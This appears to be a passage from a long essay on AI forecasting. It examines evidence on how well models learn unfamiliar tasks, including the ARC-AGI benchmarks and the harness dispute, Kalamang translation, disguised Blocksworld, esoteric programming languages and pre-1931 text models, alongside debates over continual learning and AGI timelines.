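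The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence for a longer wait. Suppose Erdil had been 50% confident in Cotra's framework, and had thought a demonstration by the end of 2025 was 30% likely if the framework was right and 10% likely if it was wrong. A demonstration would have raised his confidence to 75%. The lack of one would lower it only to about 44%, because he would have expected no demonstration in either case.

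Fable's success at Pokémon should have changed Cotra's views little as well, since she had already given it an 80% chance. In August 2026 she judged that AI's progress in playing games was a bit ahead of her January forecasts, but she didn't think this alone meant she had to raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones. Seeing a model score much higher on its thirtieth game of Earthborne Rangers than on its first would be more informative than seeing one finish another Pokémon game, because the improvement could not have come from a guide.

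## The ARC-AGI tests of learning from few examples

Commercial games make poor tests of quick learning because people write so much about them. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles meant to avoid this problem. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule, which the test taker must work out from a few examples. AI systems took five years to do well on them. ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test, came out in March 2026, and about five months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in one of two harnesses.

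### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet explained the idea behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough practice or building in the answers. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a woman who has played a hundred, even if she learns far more from each game. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet called intelligence a process and skill its output.

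He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. For a single task, his formula comes down to this ratio:

Efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. The full formula takes a weighted average of this ratio over many tasks.

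Sample efficiency measures only how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Chollet's measure also lowers the score for what the system already knew, so scoring GPT-3's success at unscrambling words would require finding out how much similar text it had trained on. ARC is designed to keep prior knowledge equal by relying only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world.

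### Working through a puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of several example pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its output, and a final input whose output the test taker must draw. In one puzzle from the public training set, the inputs are three by three cells and the outputs are nine by nine. One example input has yellow cells at the top left, top right and bottom middle, and the rest are black.

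The output replaces each of the three yellow cells with a small copy of the whole input and each of the six black cells with a black block. A first guess might be that the output is the input at three times the size, but that would turn each yellow cell into a solid yellow block. The remaining examples have different patterns and colours but fit the same rule of replacing every coloured cell with a copy of the input and every black cell with an empty block.

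The final input has six orange cells, so the correct output contains six copies of it, for a total of 36 orange cells out of 81. This doesn't help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, summarizes how people and programs have done on ARC-AGI-1. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first reasoning at length were still doing badly in March 2026, even though developers had greatly increased their size and training data.

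By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%. It came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. This is quick learning from few examples, but it isn't in-context learning because the weights change.

In December 2024 Chollet announced a much higher score for a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times as much computation, which would cost over $3,400 a puzzle at the same rate, it solved 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles.

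The score is still informative despite that training, because the test puzzles had different rules. But the training gave o3 about 300 practice puzzles in a format that a human test taker may be seeing for the first time. The cost also suggests that o3 reached its answers less efficiently than a person who needs half a minute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

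*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent researcher Mithil Vakde, later described training a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, with no text. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-2

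The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but made the rules longer, so a typical puzzle has several steps and takes a person about five minutes. When Chollet announced o3's result, he predicted that the new puzzles might cut its score to below 30%. In May 2025, OpenAI's public version of o3 scored about 3%. This model differed from the December preview, but its score suggests that a model could succeed on ARC-AGI-1 without a general ability to infer rules from examples.

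*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 competition was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian research group, won that year's competition with a score of 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

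The rise from 3% to 91% is not a like-for-like comparison, because OpenAI built o3 for general use, whereas competitors prepare their systems for ARC. The 2025 winners, for example, combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial puzzles. Their success shows that AI designed for ARC-AGI-2 can solve it cheaply.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In ARC-AGI-3, test takers play small games without being told what the keys do or what counts as winning. They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, on each turn, press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

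Each game has at least six levels. The first teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation set up its own studio to make games unlike existing ones and unlike each other. Staff considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition.

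Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. Many attempts failed, and the successful ones took about eight minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

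The scoring depends on how many actions an AI takes to finish each level:

Level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the AI's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first attempt. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, gives this version of the formula and cites the official scoring software for it. The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but that paper's text gives a maximum of 115%.

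Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An AI that also takes 20 actions scores 100%. If it takes 25, it scores (20/25)², or 64%, and if it takes 40, it scores 25%. An AI that finishes in 10 would score 400%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. The foundation stops the AI after five times the baseline, or 100 actions here, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of one and the sixth a weight of six, out of a total of 21. A game's score can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight, so playing the early levels very efficiently can't make up for leaving later ones unfinished. The overall score is the average across games.

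The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finishes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human baseline, earns 4.8% for that game, so it could match Opus's score by doing this in about one game in ten and scoring zero in the rest.

### The scores and the dispute over harnesses

The table shows commercial models' results on the private games. The December figures are second-hand, from Faisal's (2026) article *ARC Prize 2026* on the technology news site Paktechstan.

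| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

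OpenAI began the dispute over harnesses in July. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

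OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long session instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much as before.

ARC Prize's post on the later model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for both arrangements. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built, which for Astra are the two that OpenAI had tested on Sol. Neither harness changes the model's weights, so any improvement during a game is in-context learning.

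Astra's memory affected its score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that the widely quoted jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% compares results from different harnesses. With both models in the Standard harness, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, still very large for two months.

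ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to the narrower question of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that makes a model forget its reasoning is a poor match for their conditions. The 37-point gap probably means Astra is worse at choosing what to write down than at figuring out how a game works.

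Astra also learned from less experience than most people did. In the Provider Adapter harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tended either to fail a level or, once they understood it, to finish in about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved.

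Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Whether the early failures were failures to learn

A model might do badly at these games because it can't read the grid properly, rather than because it learns slowly. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an informal test of this, in which researchers wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, following the logic of the originals as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test at launch, finished every level of all five. The text games were not exact copies, since some of the originals depend on spatial layout, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the grids caused much of Gemini's difficulty.

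The foundation denies that perception is the limit. As evidence, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, although the model received the game in the same format both times. But Duke's harness let the model run code on its record of the game, and code can pick out objects that a model overlooks, which weakens this evidence. On another game, Opus scored 0% with and without the harness, so the harness was not always enough.

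OpenAI's experiment with Sol shows that poor memory also contributed to the low scores, because the two settings almost tripled the score without improving the model's view of the grid. The launch scores therefore reflected perception and memory as well as learning, so they weren't proof that language models couldn't learn new games, though some forecasters may have read them that way. Some of the rise since March may likewise reflect better perception and note-taking rather than better learning.

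### Training on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game, but not any practice beforehand. It therefore measures the experience in Chollet's formula but leaves out most of the prior knowledge. The human testers had never seen the games, whereas a developer could train a model on millions of similar ones.

The foundation's paper describes how a developer might do this. A model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. With enough repetition, the training puzzles could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new one. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are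 ARC's numbers for those colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones and excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. This should prevent a model from succeeding by memorising solutions, but a company could still train on thousands of invented games with hidden rules. ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had done so with Astra.

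If OpenAI did, Astra's result would be more like that of AdA, which learned quickly in the kind of world it had trained in. Astra would still have to learn each game's rules for itself, but the games would be closer to its training than they appear. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a research group, won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, so a system that its developers prepared for the test can also score highly.

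*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that Chollet's definition may tie general intelligence too closely to one class of abstract puzzle. A model could then become very good at the puzzles without becoming a better learner elsewhere. ARC Prize accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. New employees in most office jobs don't have to work out the goal by experiment, but they do have to learn preferences and exceptions that an eight-minute game couldn't contain.

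### Whether the bar keeps moving

Each time AI systems have come close to mastering one version, the foundation has released a harder one, so critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy the designers. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

The foundation replies that the tests are supposed to change, because they are meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. When Chollet announced o3's result, he set an end point, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, it had already said that mastering the test would not prove that AGI had arrived.

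This is a consistent way to define AGI, but it makes any single version a poor milestone for a forecast. The time each version lasted may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 21 months before competitors passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before Astra scored 99.9%. The comparison is rough because the systems, harnesses and standards of success differ, and companies paid much more attention to the later versions. It still suggests that developers are closing gaps of this kind much faster than they used to, whether by improving how models learn or by training them on the right material. Creating new ideas is a different ability from learning an unfamiliar game, so a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would not invalidate Astra's result.

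### Whose dates moved

Chollet had long argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them, which o3 was the first to do convincingly on ARC-AGI-1.

The change was reasonable because Chollet had designed the test years earlier to detect the ability he thought was missing. There were reasons for a smaller change: o3 had practiced on ARC puzzles and its cost was high, and its successor's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 showed that the new ability was still narrow. But by August 2025 he also had more evidence than one result, including a year of progress in models that reason before they answer.

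The foundation's public position changed more slowly than the scores. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) still thought that AGI would require new ideas. Its spring 2026 paper described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce fundamental innovations as "still well outside our reach". In September it called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but declined to call it AGI. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which was selling the model, took the opposite view at the launch. Neither Brockman nor the foundation gave a date for transformative AI.

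This result bears on the 2023 debate because it is closer to the demonstration Cotra described than the results from AdA or SIMA 2. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, without any change to its weights, and the designers had worked to make the games unlike anything that existed. But these are small puzzle games that people finish in minutes, and learning one is a much smaller step than going from platformers to a first-person shooter. Nobody can tell how far Astra's skills transferred without knowing what it trained on.

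Erdil therefore has reason to move towards Cotra's view, though not as far as he would after a clear pass. Cotra's forecast should shift for the same reason. Patel wants an AI that keeps improving at a job over months, which a game lasting minutes hardly tests. Kokotajlo never thought transformative AI needed this ability, so the result gives him little reason to change his forecast dates.

The foundation's own paper supports Kokotajlo on this point. When the best model scored 0.50%, the foundation already expected AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It thought agents could automate any field in which a model has enough knowledge and a reliable way to check its answers. On that view, ARC scores are mainly evidence about when AGI in Chollet's sense will arrive, and transformative AI could come first.

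## Tests built from material absent from the training data

The ARC Prize Foundation invented new games for ARC-AGI-3, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Other researchers have looked for material that developers are unlikely to have trained on, such as a language with almost no presence online or ideas newer than the model's training text. A model that has never seen the material can't recall it but may still succeed by recalling something similar, so a forecaster also needs to know what was familiar about the test.

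### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it in a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a language model translates between Kalamang and English using reference material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts, describes this material as a grammar textbook and 375 Kalamang sentences paired with English translations. One version of the textbook, about 50,000 tokens long, contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the complete bilingual word list. Another, about 100,000 tokens long, contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues thought most important for translation. A person would need roughly three hours to read the first and six to read the second, much longer than it takes to read GPT-3's handful of examples or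 play an eight-minute ARC game.

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a whole Kalamang textbook in its prompt, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The comparison involved only one learner, but it seemed to show that the model could apply what it read in a textbook.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped. Almost all the improvement came from its example sentences with translations, and they found no evidence that models made effective use of the grammatical explanations. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which models see in training, but not often. A conventional translation model fine-tuned for the task did about as well as a language model with the grammar book.

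The model with the book did learn from its prompt. Cotra's objection that GPT-3 only recognised which task it was doing when it translated French doesn't apply here, because a model with almost no Kalamang in its training has no Kalamang skill to draw on. But it learned mostly by reusing translated sentences, while much of what people learn at work comes from explanations, as when a new employee reads a rule and has to apply it to a case nobody has worked through for her. Aycock and colleagues published their results in September 2024, when few models reasoned at length before answering, so newer models may use explanations better.

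The test also becomes less reliable over time. *SIEVE* (2026), which still uses it, omits sample questions to avoid leaking them into training data. But it also says that the internet contains essentially one grammar book of Kalamang, which is the book used in the test, so a recent model that translates well may have read it during pre-training.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them. The plan has four steps: lift the red block, put it on the table, pick up the blue block and place it on the red one.

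Language models have been trained on many such puzzles, so a correct plan may come from memory. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group tested for this by changing the words but not the rules. In one version, "pain object" states a fact about an object, and one object can "feast" another. A correct plan still has the same number of steps in the same order, but memorised sentences about blocks no longer help.

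*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, based an argument about timelines partly on these puzzles. Even the largest models did badly on the ordinary version and solved almost none of the disguised ones. Larger models did better on the ordinary version, but perhaps only because they had absorbed more examples. The post therefore treated the disguised puzzles as the strongest evidence that scaling alone would not produce general reasoning, which it defined as careful step-by-step thought that also works in novel situations. It argued that if neither scaling nor added tools could fix the problem, dangerous AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away. That would make it hard to accept a forecast like that of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 if existing trends continued.

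The author gave a 65% chance that the current type of model, with tools, would eventually do original AI research. The author also acknowledged that the disguises were unfair, because using "feast" in this way conflicts with what a model has learned about English. A harsher version replaced the words with random strings of letters and digits that hardly anyone could follow.

A low score on long plans can also exaggerate how badly a model reasons. The post mentions an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that models fail long tasks because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step plan 46% of the time. If strange words lower its accuracy to 70% a step, it will complete the plan about once in 200 attempts, even though it still gets most steps right.

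Some of the post's other evidence turned out to be faulty. It had cited trip-planning and scheduling problems that models did badly on. A reader found that one problem required a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16 days unless each travel day counts toward both cities. Another problem left out a travel time needed to solve it. The author added a warning.

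In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an earlier model of the same kind as o3, and it did much better on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld. The author added a note that this should make readers significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason generally, and later revised the estimates in a new post.

The author was right to change their mind, because they had relied so heavily on the earlier failures. But the result mainly removes a reason to expect a long wait. The disguise changes the vocabulary of a well-known puzzle, and the disguised puzzles had already been published, so a developer could have trained on them. Planning a few moves under rules stated in the prompt is also much easier than learning a job.

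Readers of the post disagreed about what the failures had implied in the first place. One thought they made timelines longer, but not by enough to rule out very short ones. Another thought they mostly increased the uncertainty in both directions, because if language models lacked some essential ingredient, a small system that had it might become powerful sooner than the trends suggested. A third expected language models to lead to AGI by automating the search for better algorithms, without having to become AGI themselves. Someone replied that models were bad at searching in unfamiliar domains. A similar objection applies to Kokotajlo's forecast, since AI research involves a lot of searching for things nobody has tried.

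### Programming in rare languages

Testing models on the same problems in Python and in a rare programming language makes it easier to tell how much the unfamiliar language matters. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for solutions in five languages that programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

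Models received full documentation for each language but at first couldn't run their programs, and none scored above 7% in any language. Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely helped: Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, although the scores they list for each model and language imply only about 0.25. With up to five rounds of feedback from running the code, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in several directions across a grid.

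Examples can help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite work by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a condensed language related to Python.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models working as agents on the same problems. An agent could edit files, run its code without limit and keep what it had written from one problem to the next. It could submit a solution to each problem's hidden tests up to three times. The table gives GPT-5.4's results under both arrangements, along with the number of projects labelled with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub. For comparison, Python has 684,596 projects.

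| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, which leaves later models almost no room to improve on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, averaged 11.3%. The six models in the experiment had scored much closer together on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports in popular Python projects, where their developers reported 73.0% to 79.6%. A forecaster who followed only that benchmark would have missed a large difference in how well the models handle unfamiliar languages.

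The best agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 themselves. On one problem, Opus first wrote and submitted a short Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language.

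These figures suggest that running code and keeping files raised the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved from two to 29, and that turning the task into Python accounted for most of the remaining improvement. The first gain involves learning within a session, since the agent has to find out by trial what works. The second depends on a skill that developers had trained extensively. This supports Cotra's and Kokotajlo's view that specialists in coding could do a great deal without human-like transfer, because an agent can sometimes turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. It can do so only when it has exact rules and a quick way to check its work, and many jobs provide neither.

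Describing the method to weaker models was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to generate the code and test it. It solved 64 when the researchers gave it working Python tools built from the stronger models' methods, but no solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. As with Kalamang, an explanation helped much less than material the model could use directly, though the two tasks are very different.

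Sharma and colleagues don't claim that any of the languages is certain to be new to the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. Even 2,028 Brainfuck projects contain far more code than a human beginner would read. The low scores are also harder to interpret because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose. An experienced programmer who had only the documentation and couldn't run any code would probably do badly too. A new language designed for the test and pleasant to use would better separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

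### Models that stop in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, controlled the training data instead of looking for gaps in it. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

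They then tested whether models trained on the old text could learn Python, which appeared 60 years after the cutoff. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new one to complete. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The old-text models did much worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct answers were either single-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

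Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts a model could also get a one-character change right by luck. The result shows a little learning from the prompt, but far less than a person with a basic education would need to become a programmer.

Errors in the training text may have contributed to the poor results, along with missing knowledge of computers. Software transcribed the old text from scans of printed pages and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, a model trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

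The old-text model did better after direct training in programming. Its model card, *talkie-1930-coder*, describes a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software agents at work. This version fixed an average of 20 out of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.48%. That is poor by current standards, but fixing a real bug in a large project is much harder than changing a plus to a minus. Direct training gave the model some ability in a field that its pre-training had barely covered, but it took far more examples than a human apprentice would see.

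A cutoff date is also hard to enforce. The 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably because some training documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction, but its weak coding results suggest that little about Python leaked in. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train the chat version, which gave it further modern influence. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this influence in a smaller model by limiting its training answers to words found in historical documents. They also compiled 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and whether that knowledge stops at the cutoff.

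A more ambitious test would be whether these models can arrive at discoveries made after their training data ends. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests using a helicopter patent from 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Success would be much stronger evidence than writing a Python one-liner, provided the questions didn't give the idea away. So far they have only measured how well their model predicts the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It predicts descriptions of events after 1930 less well, with accuracy falling especially for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off.

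### Why there is no scale of distance

Each of these designs changes some things and leaves others familiar.

| Test | New or rare for the model | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised Blocksworld | The words for objects and moves | The logic of the puzzle |
| Kalamang | The vocabulary and grammar | English and the task of translating |
| Rare programming languages | The commands and layout | The problems, and how to solve them in Python |
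| Python for a model of 1930 | Computers and everything written about them | English, arithmetic and logic |

Of these tests, disguised Blocksworld is probably the closest to a model's training, and Python is the furthest for the 1930 model. Kalamang and Brainfuck are much harder to rank against each other, because Kalamang involves new words for familiar meanings, while Brainfuck is an awkward way to express familiar procedures.

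GitHub project counts, one way to estimate a task's distance from the training data, predict the scores badly. Without tools, models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, although Whitespace has more projects. With tools, Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages for most models. The distance seems to depend on both the task and how the model can approach it.

Another possible measure of unfamiliarity is surprise, which is how improbable a model finds a text, in bits. Researchers can measure it without knowing what the model trained on, but it reflects the wording more than the skill involved. Replacing the words in a Blocksworld puzzle with random strings makes the text extremely surprising without changing the puzzle, while a difficult new idea in plain English might produce little surprise.

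Machine learning theory offers a more exact definition. Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010 that, for classifiers that sort items into two groups,

error on new material ≤ error on old material + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the old and new material, and λ is the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on both. The distance d depends on which classifiers are considered, so a task has no fixed distance from the training data. Estimating d also requires samples of both the old and new material, which outsiders rarely have. The formula gives only an upper limit on a classifier's error, so a classifier may do well even when d is large.

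Researchers can still measure how much a particular change lowers a particular model's performance by changing one thing at a time, as they did with the words in Blocksworld or the programming language in Sharma and Chopra's problems. But this doesn't give them a unit for comparing that change with the step from platform games to shooters, or from a model's training to a job that wasn't part of it.

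## The gap between human and machine data needs

Nobody has a unit for how far a task is from a model's training, but it is easier to estimate how much data people and models learn from. Patel estimates that a person growing up learns from about 200 million words, while a leading model learns from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He and several well-known researchers see such differences as a reason to expect transformative AI later. Their conclusion depends on the gap being large and on it delaying transformative AI, and the evidence is much better for the size of the gap than for the delay.

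### Models that don't improve on the job

Patel (2025) made his case in June of that year, after spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His main complaint, which he later put to Amodei, was that they didn't improve with practice as his human editors did. Researchers call this ability continual learning, usually meaning that experience after release changes the model's weights.

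He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom gets one attempt and leaves written notes for the next. Models learned his style within a session, especially after he rewrote a bad paragraph himself, but they lost it when the session ended. Summaries of the session helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together because its summary left out the reason for the change.

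Patel gave dates by which he thought each of two abilities was as likely as not.

| Ability | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| Do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts | 2028 |
| Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 2032 |

He said his experience with the tools had lengthened his timelines. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar work within five years.

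Patel's forecast also has a long tail, because he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030. Developers were increasing training computation more than fourfold a year, which he thought could not continue past then. But he thought AI would become far more valuable once continual learning was solved, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned. He expected plenty of warning, since companies would probably release a flawed early version of it first.

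Patel's experience is a reasonable guide to his own work, but readers disputed his diagnosis. In a comment on his essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. The blogger Zvi thought Patel could get much more out of the models with better tools, as he wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Greenblatt also noted that AI agents were still failing at programming tasks that take a person three hours. A new employee learns little about a company in that time, so something other than a lack of continual learning must have been holding the agents back.

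### Two researchers who also expect a wait

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a broader claim in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that continual learning is only part of the problem. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

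He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years, and he doubted that training at 100 times the current scale would transform what AI can do. He believed some principle of learning was missing but declined to describe it, so outsiders can't judge whether it would work. His company also depends on the existing approach reaching its limits.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, estimated in Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy* that AI agents someone would hire in place of an intern were about ten years away. He listed continual learning as one of several things agents lacked. He called the ten-year figure an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

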